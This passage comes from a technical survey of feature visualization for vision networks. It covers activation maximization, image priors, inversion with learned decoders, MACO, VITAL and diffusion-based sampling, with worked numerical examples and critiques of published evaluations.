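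However, maximizing a score can also excite other outputs, some more than the target. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an image for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Maximizing the score is therefore better for learning what raises an output, while maximizing the probability is better for learning what distinguishes a class from other classes.

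The target can also be a direction. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to the learned features of a sparse autoencoder, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximizes the sum of several neurons that contributed to a prediction. For a direction $v$ that stands for a concept such as "boat", *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximizes

$$\frac{v \cdot a(x)}{\|a(x)\|}$$

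Without the division, an image could score well just by making every activation in the layer larger. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) maximizes the response that a model predicts in a region of a person's visual cortex. When people viewed the resulting images in a brain scanner, the targeted regions responded, so the images had captured something that also held outside the model.

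### One picture or several

A synthetic image shows one way to excite a unit, and there may be others. Starting again from different noise doesn't reliably find them. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of photographs, and most starts led to roughly the same picture, but this was no longer true with 20 × 20 patches. Results for large convolutional networks are also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that different starts often converge to similar images, while Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, show a unit for which four starts gave what look like four variants of a vehicle's wheel. Similar images from several starts are therefore weak evidence that a unit has only one feature.

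*Feature Visualization* instead makes several images at once and rewards them for being different. For each image, it computes the Gram matrix of a layer's channels:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p a_i(p)\, a_j(p)$$

The matrix records which channels are active together and how strongly, but not where, so moving the same pattern to another corner doesn't count as a difference. If $g_m$ is the matrix for image $m$ written out as one long vector, the diversity term is

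$$C = -\sum_m \sum_{n \ne m} \frac{g_m \cdot g_n}{\|g_m\|\,\|g_n\|}$$

Two images that activate the same channels in the same proportions contribute −1 for each ordering of the pair, and two that activate entirely different channels contribute 0. The ascent then maximizes $C$ together with the unit's activation on all the images.

The diversity term helps show that one unit in GoogLeNet seems to detect the texture of fur. A viewer might well conclude from the unit's single synthetic image that it detects the top of a dog's head, because the image contains two eyes and edges that curve downwards. The images made with the diversity term all share the texture of fur, but some have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. Dataset examples broadly confirm the fur reading and even include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

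For the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, the diverse images include all three. They show that the unit is polysemantic, which a viewer could easily miss with a single picture. No sensible category covers animal faces and car bodies but little else, so the extra pictures don't lead to a better description of one feature.

Synthetic images can also reveal features that the top dataset examples leave out. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) describe one such case in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. In a network like AlexNet, they found a channel whose nine top photographs all suggest dogs' faces. When they pointed a webcam at a flowered blanket, the channel responded to the flowers. The synthetic images partly show this response, but none of the nine photographs contains flowers.

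The diversity term can add unrelated things to an image, such as eyes, or separate images in unnatural ways. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a unit that responds to balls. Ideally there would be separate pictures of footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, but the results are mixtures. Nguyen and colleagues list other ways to get variety, such as starting from the average of each cluster of similar training images, or exciting a second unit at the same time (a bird unit with an apron unit, then the same bird unit with a candle unit). All of them require someone to decide how different the pictures should be. It seems best to treat each new picture as a hypothesis and check it against dataset examples, as with the fur.

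### Why plain ascent produces noise

When the only constraint is a limit on pixel values, the algorithm usually produces fine-grained noise for a deep unit and rarely a picture that people can recognize, as with the "bell pepper."

One is the number of pixels. Near a given image, a ReLU network is affine with template $A$. If every pixel value changes by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the activation, the total change is

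$$\varepsilon \sum_i |A_i|$$

A colour image of 227 × 227 pixels has 154,587 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. People can use this fact to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. If activation maximization for the "ostrich" output starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of noise, the result may still look like a school bus to people while the network labels it an ostrich. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that networks are trained only on natural images, so their behaviour on other images is essentially unspecified.

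This explains why meaningless changes can excite a unit, but not why they form such fine patterns. Part of the answer lies in filters that move more than one pixel at a time. Take a row of seven pixels and a filter of width 3 and stride 2, with all weights equal to 1. It fits in three places, covering pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7. The gradient of the sum of its outputs is

$$(1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1)$$

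because pixels 3 and 5 each lie in two windows. The filter is perfectly smooth, but its gradient alternates from pixel to pixel. In two dimensions the factors multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others, in a checkerboard pattern. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain that this happens whenever the stride doesn't divide the filter's width evenly, and that trained weights can cause similar patterns even when it does. They attribute other, less regular noise to max pooling, which sends the whole signal to one cell in each window.

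Yosinski and colleagues suggest a further cause of the noise. Natural images contain more energy at low spatial frequencies than at high ones. In the networks they measured, the five first-layer edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five with the highest. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds may therefore need much larger weights on the high-frequency filters. Backpropagation multiplies the signal by those same weights, so the gradient would contain too much fine detail. They call this hypothesis tentative, and *Feature Visualization* says the noise is still not fully understood.

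### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

The oldest remedies make fine detail expensive. Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used as a penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} \Big( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2}$$

For a single row of pixels with $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 3 for the noisy row (0, 1, 0, 1) and 1 for the clean edge (0, 0, 1, 1). It is also 1 for a gradual ramp such as (0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1), so this penalty removes noise without preferring soft edges to sharp ones. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty for the sharp edge is still 1, but the penalty for the ramp falls to 0.25, so the picture gets blurrier. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose $\beta = 2$ anyway, because $\beta = 1$ left isolated bright spikes at the points where the network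 samples the image.

Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image directly. Their update is

$$x \leftarrow r\big(x + \eta \nabla a(x)\big)$$

where $r$ is any operation that makes the image a little more regular. Blurring with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ multiplies the component at frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, so it acts like a penalty that grows with frequency. It weakens genuine edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves strong edges, reduces this side effect slightly.

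Yosinski and colleagues also set some pixels to zero, either because their values were small or because they contributed little to the activation. They estimated each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient, much as the basic rule of relevance propagation does. They tried 300 random settings for combining these operations, looked at the results and kept four. The best one blurred the image every four steps and reduced all pixel values very slightly at each step. They report that a viewer who sees several pictures can guess the class of nearly every output. Because they chose the settings by looking at the pictures, this is evidence that the pictures are readable but not that they are faithful to the network.

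Random shifts work on a different principle. Instead of penalizing detail, they require the image to excite the unit wherever it sits on the network's grid. The target becomes the average

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[a(\mathrm{shift}_\tau(x))\big]$$

over small displacements $\tau$, and the algorithm simply draws a new displacement at every step. In the stride-2 example, the gradient away from the borders alternates between 1 and 2. Averaging it with a copy moved by one pixel gives 1.5 everywhere, and the checkerboard disappears. An edge survives the averaging as long as the unit responds to it in both positions. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that shifts produced larger and crisper structures in a picture of AlexNet's "tree frog" output.

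To make most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* takes 2,560 steps, and at each step it randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5° and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Among later papers, *Probing the Probes* adopts these random transformations, and *SALVE* combines transformations with total variation and a penalty on large pixel values.

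All these remedies treat fine detail as noise. If a unit responded to a fine checkerboard, the remedies would suppress the pattern that the picture should show. In probabilistic terms, each penalty corresponds to a prior over images.

### Changing the coordinates

Another way to reduce the noise is to describe the image by numbers other than its pixel values. Let $x = Bz$, where $B$ is an invertible matrix, and run the ascent on $z$. If $f$ is the quantity to maximize, including any penalty on $x$, its gradient with respect to $z$ is $B^T \nabla f(x)$. Translated back into pixels, a step is

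$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, B B^T\, \nabla f(x)$$

The matrix $BB^T$ changes the direction of the step but not the location of the optima, because every image $x$ corresponds to exactly one $z$, with the same value of $f$. The ascent also has the same stationary points, since $B^T\nabla f(x)$ is zero exactly when $\nabla f(x)$ is zero.

The two-pixel unit shows the difference. Keep $w = (3, 4)$, the same penalty and the same step size, but let $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = z_2/2$. The second pixel then moves at a quarter of its former speed:

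| Step | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2.25, 3) | (2.25, 0.94) |
| 3 | (2.625, 3.5) | (2.625, 1.32) |
| Limit | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

Both paths end at (3, 4), but stopping after three steps would give two rather different pictures. If $x_1$ is the strength of a coarse pattern and $x_2$ that of a fine one, the new coordinates delay the fine detail. If there are several local optima, the altered path may also end at a different optimum.

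*Feature Visualization* chooses coordinates in which the values of natural images are uncorrelated and equally variable. It handles positions with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The correlation between two pixels depends mostly on the distance and direction between them, so the strengths of different waves are nearly uncorrelated. The method then scales each frequency to have the same energy in natural images. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers measured the covariance $\Sigma$ of the three colours in the training images, factored it as $\Sigma = LL^T$ and used $L$ to convert uncorrelated colour coordinates into red, green and blue.

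With this choice, $BB^T$ is approximately the covariance matrix of natural images, so each step favours the kinds of variation common in photographs. Low frequencies, which are strong in photographs, therefore grow faster than fine noise.

It is not settled whether the new coordinates only speed up the ascent or also act as a prior. *Feature Visualization* notes that the pictures keep improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that ordinary ascent is very slow. But the new coordinates still seem to reduce high-frequency patterns when all other remedies are turned off. Either way, the choice of coordinates helps determine the picture for anyone who stops after 2,560 steps. The objective alone is therefore an incomplete description of the method, even though no penalty appears in the formula.

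The version in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* fixes the strength of every wave and lets the ascent change only the phases, which determine how the waves line up. This is more than a change of coordinates because it rules out most images, and so it can change the optima.

### Reproducing a layer's activations

Inversion starts from a photograph $x_0$ and its activations $\Phi_0 = \Phi(x_0)$ in some layer. It then searches, again from random noise, for an image with nearly the same activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi minimized

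$$\frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda_1 \|x\|_6^6 + \lambda_2 R(x)$$

where the middle term adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, to keep them within a normal range, and $R$ is total variation with $\beta = 2$.

Suppose a layer consists of a single unit with weights (3, 4), and the original image has two pixels with values (7, 1). The unit's activation is 25, as it is for every other point on the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 25$. With a weak penalty on the image's squared length, the search returns a point very close to (3, 4), the point on that line closest to the origin. This reconstruction gives almost exactly the same activation but looks very different from the original, because the penalty, not the layer, determines its position along the line.

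Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a network almost identical to AlexNet for 100 photographs. They measured the remaining distance in activations as a percentage of the average distance between two photographs. With a stronger penalty for deeper layers, they got the following results, of which these layers are typical:

| Layer | Remaining distance | What the reconstruction keeps |
|---|---|---|
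| Convolutional 1 | 10.0% | Nearly everything |
| Convolutional 3 | 14.4% | The photograph, slightly fuzzy |
| Convolutional 5 | 25.7% | The photograph, fuzzier still |
| Fully connected 6 | 18.6% | Similar parts in a new arrangement |
| Output scores | 8.5% | Some recognizable parts |

The image reconstructed from the output scores matched its target activations most closely but was one of the least accurate pictures. This can happen because the distance compares activations rather than images. The thousand output scores are easy to match, and a great many images match them.

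Repeating the search from different noise shows which differences between images a layer ignores. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the last layers contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different places and sizes. In their 2015 article, Mahendran and Vedaldi did the same with VGG-16. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer differed slightly in the position of the legs, and a monkey reconstructed from a fully connected layer had an eye about 20% larger than in the original. They also found that, with a suitable penalty, AlexNet assigned reconstructions from most of its layers to the same class as the photograph more than 80% of the time, even when the picture looked scrambled to people.

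Here too, the penalty strongly affects how the images look. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made it much weaker, the activations still matched very well, but the images barely resembled anything natural. In a small test for the 2015 article, 13 people compared reconstructions made with different penalties and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred at least a weak penalty for every layer, and a strong one for the deepest layers.

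### Learned decoders

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to turn activations back into images. It minimizes the average squared difference between the original photograph and the output, in pixels. The best possible decoder for this goal is

$$f(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = \Phi_0\,]$$

which is the average of all natural images that share those activations. Suppose the only natural images with an activation of 25 in the two-pixel example are (7, 1) and (5, 2.5), and that they are equally common. The decoder would return (6, 1.75), while the search with a length penalty returns (3, 4). Where the images behind the same activations differ, their average is blurred, so the blur shows what the layer has discarded.

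Searching with a penalty produced sharper pictures from AlexNet's late layers than the decoder did, but the colours and positions were wrong. The decoder's pictures were blurred, yet they had the right colours and roughly the right positions, even when the decoder received only the output scores. So the activations did contain information about colour and position, which the earlier search method had failed to show. An image found by search only has to match the activations and satisfy a crude penalty, whereas the decoder has learned which colours and layouts usually go with which activations.

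For the same reason, a decoder can add things to a picture that are not in the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders on hand-designed image descriptions computed from grey photographs. These decoders often gave grass, sky and sea the right colours, though the descriptions contained no colour. When Dosovitskiy and Brox fed randomly generated activations to the decoders for AlexNet's fully connected layers, the outputs still looked somewhat realistic.

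Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. The decoder could recover each version's colour from AlexNet's output scores. Because the decoder was the same each time, its general knowledge of apples can't account for the differences, so the scores must contain information about colour. Most of that information was in the scores of unlikely classes. Setting the five largest scores to zero did little harm to the reconstruction.

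### Retained information is not a feature

A reconstruction can show that a layer retains information about, say, colour. It doesn't show which unit or direction responds to colour, or whether any single one does. Suppose someone rotates the activations by a matrix $Q$, as Bau and colleagues did. Then

$$\|Q\,\Phi(x) - Q\,\Phi_0\| = \|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|$$

and the search returns exactly the same picture, even though the rotated units match far fewer concepts. Inversion can't detect that difference, because it treats the layer as a whole.

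A reconstruction also doesn't show that the network uses the information recovered. An object's rough position can still be recovered from the output scores, although classification doesn't require it. A reconstruction may show a face clearly even when no unit in the layer detects faces, because the layer still retains the pixel information.

Inverting only some of the activations shows a little more about which units carry which information. AlexNet's early layers consist of two groups of channels that work separately, and when Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each group alone, one gave mainly blurred colour and the other mainly sharp changes in brightness. The method is much less informative for single units. Dosovitskiy and Brox switched on one class output at a time, set all the others to zero and ran the decoder. The pictures looked more like an average of all the photographs in a class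 than a typical example, and only some of them were recognizable. No real photograph produces such activations, so even a clear picture would have shown mainly how the decoder handles an input unlike any in its training.

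## Choosing the image prior, and how it changes the picture

Every penalty on a synthetic image contains an assumption about what images normally look like, and changing that assumption produces a different picture of the same unit. Newer methods replace hand-made penalties with image generators or statistics of real photographs. Their pictures look much more natural, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the unit.

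### Every penalty is a prior

Write $s(x)$ for the quantity to maximize, usually a unit's activation, and $R(x)$ for the penalty. The ascent looks for the image with the highest value of $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$. The exponential function never reverses the order of two numbers, so the same image has the highest density under

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)} = e^{s(x)}\, e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

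The factor $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ is the prior, and it doesn't involve the unit. The ascent searches for the mode of $\pi$, the most probable image under that distribution.

With the penalty $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$, the prior is a Gaussian centred on the blank image. For the earlier two-pixel unit with weights (3, 4), multiplying this prior by $e^{3x_1+4x_2}$ moves the centre to (3, 4), where the ascent ended. Total variation gives a prior that peaks at images of one flat colour, because they are the only images whose neighbouring pixels never differ. Leaving out the penalty is also an assumption. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, it treats all images, including noise, as equally likely.

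### The most probable image may be untypical

If the pixel values of a 100 × 100 grey image are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image (the mode) is all zeros, a flat grey square. But practically every sample is noise. The squared length of a sample is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each, so its length is close to 100, and more than 99% of samples have lengths between 98 and 102. The density at zero is $e^{5000}$ times the density at length 100, but there is so little volume near zero that the chance of drawing an image shorter than 50 is below $10^{-610}$.

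In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026; not the Network Dissection group) use this effect to criticize activation maximization. They argue that an optimized image can activate a unit very strongly and still be a poor example of the natural images that activate it. The Gaussian case proves only that this can happen.

With a crude prior, the mode may be a better picture than a sample. If the unit is a linear filter $w$ of length 5, then $\pi$ is a Gaussian centred on $w$. Its mode is a clean picture of the filter, while a sample adds noise of length 100 to it. Sampling makes sense only when samples from the prior look like photographs.

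To draw samples instead of climbing to the mode, one can add noise at every step. Nguyen and colleagues give this update for a class $c$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log P(c \mid x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(x) + \text{noise of size } \epsilon_3$$

The first gradient makes the classifier more confident, and the second makes the image more probable under the prior $p$. With $\epsilon_3 = 0$, the update is ordinary gradient ascent. In practice people tune the three constants separately, so the samples only roughly follow the distribution in the formula.

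### Generator networks

Nguyen and colleagues describe a method from 2016 that searches through codes instead of pixels. Its designers first trained a generator $G$ to turn 4,096 activations from a late layer of an AlexNet-like network back into photographs. It is a learned decoder like Dosovitskiy and Brox's, with an extra goal: a second network learns to tell its outputs from real photographs, and the generator learns to fool it. The search then leaves the generator alone and changes only the code $h$:

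$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big( s(G(h)) - \lambda \|h\|^2 \big)$$

The gradient runs from the unit through the image to the code. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, which gives natural colours and coherent shapes.

Earlier pictures for the "bell pepper" output often showed pieces of pepper scattered across the image. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the classifier had learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local cues such as shiny green skin. A coherent picture from the generator cannot show which, because the generator has itself learned what whole objects look like.

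The generator's pictures for one unit also varied little and resembled the nine photographs that activated the unit most. A later method added a learned prior for the codes and noise at each step, and its pictures were more varied. The generator still works beyond its training data. It produced recognizable pictures for a network that classifies scenes, and one of them showed that a hidden unit for television screens also detects the people on them.

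### Fixing the strength of every wave

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) wanted a prior too weak to produce images of objects by itself. They had found that the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* fails on newer networks. Its pictures for a vision transformer contained far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, an excess they did not observe with older networks such as VGG.

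Their method, MACO, describes an image by the strength $r$ and the phase $\varphi$ of each wave, and changes only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\, e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \text{average of } |\mathcal{F}(\text{photograph})|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and the average is over the ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues chose phases because experiments on vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

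This prior makes all images with exactly the average spectrum equally likely and all others impossible. It rules out nearly every real photograph, because hardly any matches the average exactly, and it allows many meaningless textures. It removes the excess of fine noise but contains no information about objects.

Six other classifiers recognized between 82% and 97% of the pictures MACO made for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. However, in a test on another vision transformer, MACO's random crops and added noise made the images look much more like photographs but lowered the average class score from 11.7 to about 5. Fel and colleagues also concede that showing a misleading cue may require an image that departs from the natural spectrum.

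MACO's fixed frequency strengths can be too strict a constraint. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the ascent from a real photograph and exaggerates what a unit responds to in it. When it fixed the strengths at those of the photograph, the pictures were slightly noisier and had less contrast than those from the Fourier method.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' covering task, in which people choose between two partly covered copies of a photograph. They excluded 17 people who did significantly worse than chance, which left 174. MACO's pictures raised the odds of a correct answer to about 2.5 times those of a group that saw no pictures, or to about twice those of that group when a mask faded out the pictures' unimportant areas. The Fourier pictures gave no significant advantage.

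The units in this test were all class outputs, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", so anyone who recognized broccoli in a synthetic image could answer from knowing what it looks like. The result shows that MACO makes classes recognizable, but the test didn't measure whether the method helps with hidden units.

### Matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximizing the unit with matching about 50 reference photographs. It adjusts the synthetic image until the channels in several layers have the same spread of activations as they do on those photographs. For a class, the references are random photographs with that label. For a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most.

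VITAL compares two spreads by sorting their values. Suppose a channel has activations (4, 0, 3, 1) at four positions of the synthetic image and (0, 2, 0, 0) on a reference. The largest synthetic value gets the largest reference value as its target, the second largest gets the second largest, and so on, so the targets are (2, 0, 0, 0). The loss is the average squared difference, here (4 + 0 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3.5. The reference has only one strong response, so the loss pushes down the second one in the synthetic image. This discourages the repeated patterns that ordinary ascent produces. But the position of the response in the reference does not affect the loss.

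The patches that most activate a hidden unit may share irrelevant content, such as the grass behind an animal. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. It computes this relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation.

Görgün and colleagues asked two networks to classify the pictures made for ResNet-50. One was ResNet-50 itself, and the other was CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. They included DeepInversion, an earlier method that combines the class score with statistics of activations:

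| Images | Correct by ResNet-50 | Correct by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion's row shows how little a network's verdict on its own pictures says about whether anything else can recognize them.

VITAL also did better on 90 hidden units. Its pictures activated a unit more strongly than one of the unit's 50 top photographs in about 56% of comparisons, against 26% for MACO and 31% for the Fourier method. The latter two methods explicitly maximize activation, yet their pictures usually activated the unit less than its top photographs did.

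In a study, 58 participants rated how well pictures fitted a class name, rated how well pictures of hidden units fitted the units' top patches, and described class pictures in their own words. VITAL did best in all three parts. The descriptions are the most useful evidence because participants gave them without knowing the right answer. The comparison with top patches is close to circular, since VITAL builds its pictures from the statistics of such patches.

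A more serious problem with the class pictures is that, in the standard version for ResNet-50, the loss doesn't include the class output. Two classifiers that differed only in their last layer would get the same picture for "zebra", even if one ignored stripes. The picture usefully shows how the network's earlier layers represent photographs of zebras, but not what the output responds to. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance for the class "agaric", a mushroom, the picture kept little more than the cap. They describe this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness.

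VITAL's pictures also lose local structure, as in a badly formed Persian cat. One would expect this from a method that matches how often a channel responds but not where.

### Staying as close as possible to natural images

Zhou and colleagues set out what an ideal method would do. They describe a feature by a distribution $q$ over images rather than by one picture. Samples from $q$ should activate the unit to a chosen average level $m$, and otherwise $q$ should stay as close as possible to the distribution $p$ of natural images. They measure closeness by relative entropy, in units called nats:

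$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

It is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. If $m$ is higher than the unit's average on natural images, the best choice is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ is set so that the average activation is exactly $m$. This is called exponential tilting. An image that activates the unit by one more than another gains a factor of $e^\beta$ in probability relative to it.

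The proof is short. For any other distribution $q$, split $\log(q/p)$ into $\log(q/q_\beta) + \log(q_\beta/p)$ and average under $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z$$

The first term on the right is zero only if $q = q_\beta$, the second is at least $\beta m$, and the third doesn't depend on $q$. So no distribution that reaches the target is closer to $p$ than $q_\beta$.

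The usual alternative is to keep only images whose activation exceeds a threshold, as people do when they collect top dataset examples. To compare the two methods in one dimension, let $p$ be the standard normal distribution, $s(x) = x$, and the target average 2. Tilting multiplies $e^{-x^2/2}$ by $e^{\beta x}$, which gives a normal distribution with mean $\beta$ and the same variance. So $\beta = 2$, and the KL divergence from $p$ is $\beta^2/2 = 2$ nats. Reaching the same average with a threshold requires discarding everything below about 1.57, which keeps 5.8% of the distribution and gives a divergence of $-\log 0.058$, or about 2.85 nats.

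| | Tilting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy from $p$ | 2.0 nats | 2.85 nats |
| Share of samples between 1.57 and 1.67 | 4% | 18% |
| Share of probability that shifts if the target rises to 2.1 | 4% | 21% |

The second row shows that many of the images that pass a threshold have only just passed it, which Zhou and colleagues call boundary bias. The third row shows that a small change in the threshold replaces many of the examples, which could change a viewer's idea of the feature.

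In terms of tilting, activation maximization with $\beta = 1$ and a penalty equal to $-\log p(x)$ is a search for the mode of $q_\beta$. Researchers therefore have to choose a prior, a strength, and whether to show the mode or samples.

The tilted distribution is defined as the closest to $p$ in relative entropy among those that reach the target. The thresholded distribution also reaches the target, so it can't be closer. I wouldn't conclude from this that people understand a feature better from tilted samples, which is an empirical question. Tilting also keeps images that activate the unit weakly. In the example, a third of the samples have activations below the threshold, and 2% have negative activations.

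A researcher also cannot get the benefits by reweighting a fixed collection of photographs. If three photographs have activations of 10, 9 and 5, then $\beta = 1$ gives them weights of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. With $\beta = 3$, the first gets 95%. A strong tilt on a small collection amounts to picking the top example, so the method needs a source of new images.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models provide that source. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps.

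DiffExplainer and DEXTER, two methods from 2025, use a diffusion model that takes a text prompt, and adjust the prompt until the resulting images activate the unit. DiffExplainer adjusts the numbers that encode the prompt, while DEXTER adjusts the words. Zhou and colleagues object that these methods can reach only the image distributions that some prompt can produce. That may be good enough for a class output, which has a name, but a hidden feature may have no description. On one feature, DEXTER's best result reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This comparison comes from a competing group and uses a kind of feature for which they consider DEXTER unsuitable.

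Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the final clean image, and the method shifts the noisy image in the direction that would raise the unit's activation on that prediction. Using a single prediction is an approximation, because exact sampling from $q_\beta$ would require averaging $e^{\beta s}$ over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Zhou and colleagues also stop these shifts whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap, so the samples no longer come from one tilted distribution, even approximately.

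They tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They first trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers, then picked 100 of the learned features at random. They tuned each method to reach similar activations and scored the pictures with two automatic measures of image quality, for which higher is better:

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
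|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 |

Neither measure takes the feature into account, so a good-looking picture of the wrong thing would score well. Zhou and colleagues inadvertently showed this weakness when they replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces. The scores worsened to 0.48 and 6.74 but were still better than MACO's, even though such a model seems unlikely to draw a feature for, say, mesh properly.

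Four people and two AI models then looked at sets of four pictures without knowing which method had made them. They described what the four had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 to 4:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
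| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six put EnergyDPS first, but they disagreed about the size of its lead. Person 1 saw almost no difference from MACO, while person 3 rated MACO close to the bottom of the scale. The four people's average ratings come to 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. (Zhou and colleagues' own summary gives 2.92, 1.92 and 1.95, which reverses the order of the last two.)

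This test is limited by its small panel and because nobody had to predict an activation. Four clear pictures of dogs would get a high rating even if the feature had nothing to do with dogs.

Sampling images that activate a feature at several strengths can show things that a single image that activates it most strongly does not. For one feature, weakly activating samples showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, and strongly activating ones showed a tennis ball.

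Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images favours natural-looking results and may miss other things the model relies on. For example, a generator trained on photographs would be unlikely to produce the simple drawings that strongly activated GoogLeNet's curve detector.

### What came from the unit and what from the prior

Even perfect sampling from $q_\beta$ would not solve this problem. Suppose a unit has activation 1 on every image that contains a dog's snout and 0 on all others, and that 90% of natural images with snouts also show eyes. Tilting multiplies the probability of every image with a snout by the same factor, so 90% of the samples with snouts still show eyes, whatever $\beta$ is. A viewer would probably not guess from these samples that the unit's activation doesn't depend on eyes. *Feature Visualization* warns that strong priors bring back the misleading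 correlations found in dataset examples, and here the prior fully restores the one between snouts and eyes.

An image can strongly activate a unit even when most of its content comes from something else, so checking the finished picture's activation doesn't show how much the feature contributed either. Zhou and colleagues guided their sampler with both a feature and a prompt for a great white shark. As they gave the prompt more weight, the content of the pictures changed drastically, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18.

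Running the generator without guidance from the unit is an easy first check. If the unguided samples contain grass as often as the guided ones, the grass is not evidence about the unit. Repeating the search with a different prior also helps, since content that appears with only one prior is suspect. But two generators trained on the same photographs both learn the correlations in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

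A researcher can also change the network and keep the prior. Nguyen and colleagues describe a classifier trained on photographs whose red, green and blue channels had been reordered. The pictures the generator produced for this classifier's outputs also had the wrong colours, so the prior had not corrected them. This is good evidence that the prior preserves what the network learned about colour, but it doesn't show that the prior would do the same for a strange shape that the generator can't produce.

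The most reliable check is to treat the picture as a guess and test it on photographs made without the prior. Nguyen and colleagues used the generator to find images for which a captioning network would produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no bird. The generator might have been at fault, so they took a real photograph of a bird on a branch and edited out the bird, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

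## Plotting recurrent units along a sequence

The counterpart to an activation map for a recurrent unit is a line of text, with each character or word coloured by the unit's value at that point. These plots are simple to make, and a few are very easy to read. It is harder to find units worth plotting and to check that they do what they appear to do.

### Colouring text by one cell

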